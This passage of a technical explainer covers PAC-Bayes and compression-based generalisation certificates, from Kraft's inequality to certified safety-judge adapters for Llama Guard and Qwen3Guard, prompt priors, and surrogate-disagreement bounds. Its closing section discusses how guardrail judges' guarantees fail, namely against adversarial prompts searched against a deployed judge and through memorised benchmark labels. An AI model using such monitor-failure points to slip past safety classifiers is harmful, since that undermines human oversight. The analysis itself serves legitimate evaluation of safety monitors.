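The last option is a posterior that puts all its probability on the deployed model c. The KL divergence is then ln(1/P(c)), where P is the prior. This is infinite for a continuous prior, so the model must come from a countable set. Rounding a network's weights to a few bits makes the set of possible networks countable, and a code for the rounded networks defines the prior.

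A code assigns each model a string of bits. It is prefix-free if no string is the beginning of another. Flip a fair coin repeatedly until the flips spell out one of the strings. They spell a particular string of length L with probability 2^(-L), and they cannot spell two strings, because one would have to begin the other. The sum of 2^(-L) over all models is therefore at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. Call this sum Z and define

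P(c) = 2^(-L(c))/Z.

Then ln(1/P(c)) = L(c) ln 2 + ln Z, and since Z ≤ 1,

KL(Q||P) ≤ L(c) ln 2.

An ordinary compressed file is not prefix-free, because a longer file may begin with the same bits. The remedy is to state the file's length first, in a code that marks its own end. With the Elias δ code, a file of b bits needs

L = b + ⌊log2 b⌋ + 2⌊log2(⌊log2 b⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 bits,

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. For b = 80, the announcement takes 11 bits and the penalty is 91 ln 2 = 63 nats. For b = 576 it takes 16 bits and the penalty is 410 nats. With 1,000 examples and a training error of 5%, the two certificates would be 17.3% and 45.5%.

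Some papers define P using the model's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the model. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but an upper bound is enough for the certificate, and any explicit encoding of the model provides one.

The resulting certificate is

kl(training error||true error) ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(ξ(m)/δ))/m.

This is the Occam's Razor bound with an added binomial correction, ln ξ(m), which gives no benefit for a point mass. For the 80-bit file, the plain bound gives 16.9%, compared with 17.3% with the correction. "PAC-Bayes" in the title of a compression paper therefore refers more to where the formula came from than to what the certificate uses.

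### From ImageNet to language models

Zhou and colleagues (2019) used code lengths to bring certificates to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and more than a million photographs. They reasoned that a network that can be compressed without losing accuracy should do well on new data. Their upper bound on the error rate was 96.5% for a compressed network, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. This bound is weak, but it was the first certificate at this scale to show that a network did better than guessing.

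Lotfi and colleagues improved on this in "PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization" (2022). They trained each network inside a low-dimensional random subspace, so that a few coordinates determined every weight, then rounded and encoded those coordinates. This gave an upper bound of 93.5% on ImageNet error, which a learned prior then lowered to 40.9%.

In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues moved to language models with a method called SubLoRA. LoRA, a common way to adapt a model with less computation, freezes each weight matrix and trains only two thin matrices whose product is added to it. SubLoRA also restricts the training of the thin matrices to a random subspace. The usual loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, has no upper limit, so they mixed a little uniform probability into the predictions to bound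 it. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, the certified upper bounds were about 96% on the error rate at guessing the next token and about 78% on the chance that the correct token was not among the model's ten likeliest. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, random guessing would almost always be wrong.

### Judges that label outputs safe or unsafe

Certificates became much tighter when the task became narrower. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) studies guardrail models, which classify a prompt and its response together as safe or unsafe. These models already contain much information about unsafe text, so adapting one to new guidelines should take few bits. The certificate bounds the error of the complete judge but counts only those bits, because the frozen base model is part of the decoder.

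They adapted two sizes of Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion weights) and three sizes of Qwen3Guard (0.6, 4 and 8 billion). The four benchmarks have between 792 and 300,567 training examples. Egida contains attempts to talk safety-trained models into harmful answers, and five human annotators voted on each label. OpenAI Moderation contains user prompts only. Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails contain exchanges with a language model.

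The judges were trained in the ordinary way, and Lamb and colleagues rounded and encoded the adapter only afterwards. Their smallest adapters build on an existing design with as little as one trainable number per layer, which scales a fixed, pseudo-random change to all of that layer's matrices. Rounding to two bits leaves three possible values, -1, 0 and 1, so each layer's change is reversed, absent or applied. A scale sets the size of the steps.

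For the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard, which has 32 layers, the numbers themselves take 64 bits. The standard procedure also stores a separate 16-bit scale for each layer, which adds 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues used one scale for all layers, which reduced the total to 80 bits. Recording the random seed and which of the tested settings they chose takes a few more bits.

The table gives the error rates of these adapters, which the paper calls LoRA-GT. Each cell lists the error on separate test data, then the certificate, with δ = 0.05.

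| Judge | Egida (792 training examples) | OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | Aegis 2.0 (28,984) | BeaverTails (300,567) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.8% / 36.7% | 15.8% / 25.8% | 17.7% / 18.6% | 16.8% / 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 20.4% / 39.5% | 20.2% / 30.5% | 28.2% / 32.2% | 21.3% / 22.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 17.3% / 36.1% | 14.9% / 29.8% | 13.9% / 22.7% | 16.5% / 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.4% / 25.9% | 17.6% / 23.5% | 18.2% / 20.0% |
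| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.8% / 36.0% | 14.3% / 26.5% | 15.1% / 17.8% | 16.2% / 16.9% |

On BeaverTails the certificates are within two percentage points of the test error, and on Egida they are 19 to 24 points above it. The size of the base model hardly affects the certificates, which are about the same for the judge with 0.6 billion weights and the one with 8 billion, because the code length depends on the adapter.

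Ordinary LoRA adapters got no useful certificate in any test. On BeaverTails their codes take 0.8 million to 28 million bits, or at least 2.6 bits per training example. However, they were more accurate than the certified adapters, so requiring a certificate of this kind may mean accepting more errors. On Egida their test error was 8.7% to 11.2%, 3 to 9 points lower than that of the certified adapters. On Aegis, the smaller Llama Guard had an error rate of 11.8% with LoRA and 28.2% with the tiny adapter. The comparison slightly favours LoRA because its figures are for the setting with the lowest test error.

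The best level of compression depends on the sample size. Two-bit rounding gave the lower certificates on the two small benchmarks. Four-bit rounding did so on the two large ones, where a slightly higher training error raises the certificate more than a few dozen extra bits do. Choosing by certificate can also favour too simple a judge when data are scarce. For the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, it gave an adapter with a test error of 20.4%. Choosing by the error on a held-out tenth of the data gave a judge with a longer code and a test error of 16.8%, but a certificate of 56.8%.

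Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the judge's probability of one label and the truth (1 or 0). This risk matters to users who block outputs above some probability threshold. The certificates were between 0.129 and 0.160 on BeaverTails and between 0.307 and 0.337 on Egida. The Egida certificates show very little, because a judge that always answered "50%" would have a Brier risk of 0.25.

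The paper uses the version of Catoni's bound that holds for all parameter values at once, which equals kl inversion. Square-root bounds were about 1.5 points higher on average, and two other bounds were about 7 points higher. The comparison leaves out the Occam's Razor bound with kl inversion, which would have been lower than all of them. On Egida, dropping the correction for the binomial sum would remove 3.7 nats, or roughly half a percentage point.

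A bound from a held-out set is still hard to beat. Lamb and colleagues found that setting aside about 10% of the two small benchmarks, or about 1% of Aegis, gave tighter guarantees than their certificates. The Egida test set has only 196 examples, but 33 errors on it would give a Chernoff test-set bound of 24%, compared with the certificate of 36.7% for the same judge. The certificate does leave every labelled example available for training, which helps when labels are scarce, but the tiny adapters it requires seem unlikely to need many examples.

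### Prompts

The shortest description of an adapted language model may be its prompt. Akinwande and colleagues (2023) treated each possible prompt as a classifier and set its prior probability to the probability that a language model would write it. For image classification with plenty of data, their certificates were often within a few percentage points of the test error. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, looked for useful certificates from far fewer examples.

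The task was to detect hate speech in online comments. A search program rewrote the prompt step by step, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash applied it. Giving the language model some text to condition on first changed the prior. When this text was a statement that the prompt would be about classifying hate speech, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a negative log prior probability of only 17.4 nats.

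| Prompt | Text before the prompt | Penalty in nats | Training error | Test error | Certificate at 160 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | None | 39.6 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 81.8% |
| Written by hand | Task description | 26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64.4% |
| Optimized for accuracy | Task description | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| Optimized for the bound | None | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 73.4% |
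| Optimized for the bound | Task description | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

The prompt optimized for accuracy was long and specific. It had the lowest training error but a higher test error than the short prompt. The penalty is meant to discourage this kind of overfitting.

The best certificate, an error bound of 46.8% with δ = 0.1, is only just below the 50% error of a coin flip. Applying kl inversion to the same numbers would give 37%. The theorem also assumes that the sample size m is fixed in advance, but the search tested promising prompts on more examples. A union bound over the possible sizes would account for this, adding at most ln 160 = 5.1 nats and raising the 37% to 40%.

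Madras and colleagues also tried a prior based on a text optimized to make successful prompts from an earlier run on the task more probable. The resulting prompt had the lowest test error, 10.4%, but its certificate was 58.7%. Such a prior is valid only if the earlier run used different examples from those used to compute the certificate.

### Borrowing a certificate from a surrogate

All the certified models so far had to be small, noisy or heavily rounded. *Bound to Disagree*, by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, certifies a network as it stands, with the help of a second model. Call the target f and the certifiable surrogate h. Whenever f errs, either h errs too or the two give different labels, so

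true error of f ≤ true error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Any method can bound the first term. The learner can bound the second without labels by running both models on fresh inputs, counting the disagreements and applying the binomial tail inversion.

The table shows results for a convolutional network on MNIST and the larger ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.01 for each of the two steps. The target networks' test errors were 0.5% on MNIST and 5.8% on CIFAR-10.

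| Surrogate | MNIST: surrogate's certificate | MNIST: target's certificate | CIFAR-10: surrogate's certificate | CIFAR-10: target's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed network | 2.5% | 3.5% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes randomized network | 2.3% | 4.8% | 14.0% | 28.1% |
| Network trained on a random subset of the data | | 1.8% | | 17.4% |

Bounds that apply directly to the target were far looser. One gave 87% and 91%, and another was above a hundred million. But the best surrogate was a network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. If the roughly 9,000 CIFAR-10 images used to count disagreements had labels, a test-set bound on the target would be about 6.6%. The method therefore makes sense when fresh inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

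Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that they had adapted to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They trained each surrogate to imitate its target on unlabelled reviews. Because the surrogate depends on the inputs used to measure disagreement, its code length enters the bound twice. The surrogates' adapters took about 2 kilobytes. On a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, DistilBERT had a certificate of 0.059 and a test loss of 0.012, while GPT-2 had a certificate of 0.152 and a test loss of 0.010.

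The disagreement count is useful even when neither model has a certificate. Someone who rounds a model's weights to make it faster can use the count to bound how much accuracy the rounding loses. For 4-bit versions of these two models, the bound was about 2%.

### Which data the certificate covers

A certificate for a judge applies to one distribution of prompts and responses. It no longer applies if the supervised model, its system prompt or the mix of users changes. The Egida responses come from ten language models, and the certificate covers that mixture rather than any single model. A certificate can cover adversarial prompts, since Egida consists of them. But if an attacker studies the deployed judge and searches for prompts that cause it to err, those prompts come from a new distribution, which no bound in this family covers.

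Lamb and colleagues note that recomputing the certificate for an existing adapter on a new distribution takes one pass over a labelled sample from that distribution. Because the adapter was trained without that sample, the code length is unnecessary, and the simpler and tighter test-set bound applies.

The certified error is also an average, so a judge with a certificate of 17% could make most of its errors in one category of harm. The average gives equal weight to harmful responses that the judge passes and harmless ones that it blocks.

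The frozen base model must not depend on the certifying examples. It may have learned a great deal from similar data, which is why 80 bits can be enough, but it must not have been trained on these particular examples with their labels. If it had memorized them, the judge could have a training error near zero with a very short code, and the formula would give a low certificate whatever the true error. The code length would not expose the problem, because the memorized labels would be stored in the base model, a part of the decoder that the code length does not count.

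All four benchmarks are public, and every certificate in Lamb and colleagues' table is valid only if the benchmarks were not in the base models' training data. They write that they are "not aware of" any such overlap. A user can remove the doubt by certifying on examples collected after the base model was finished.
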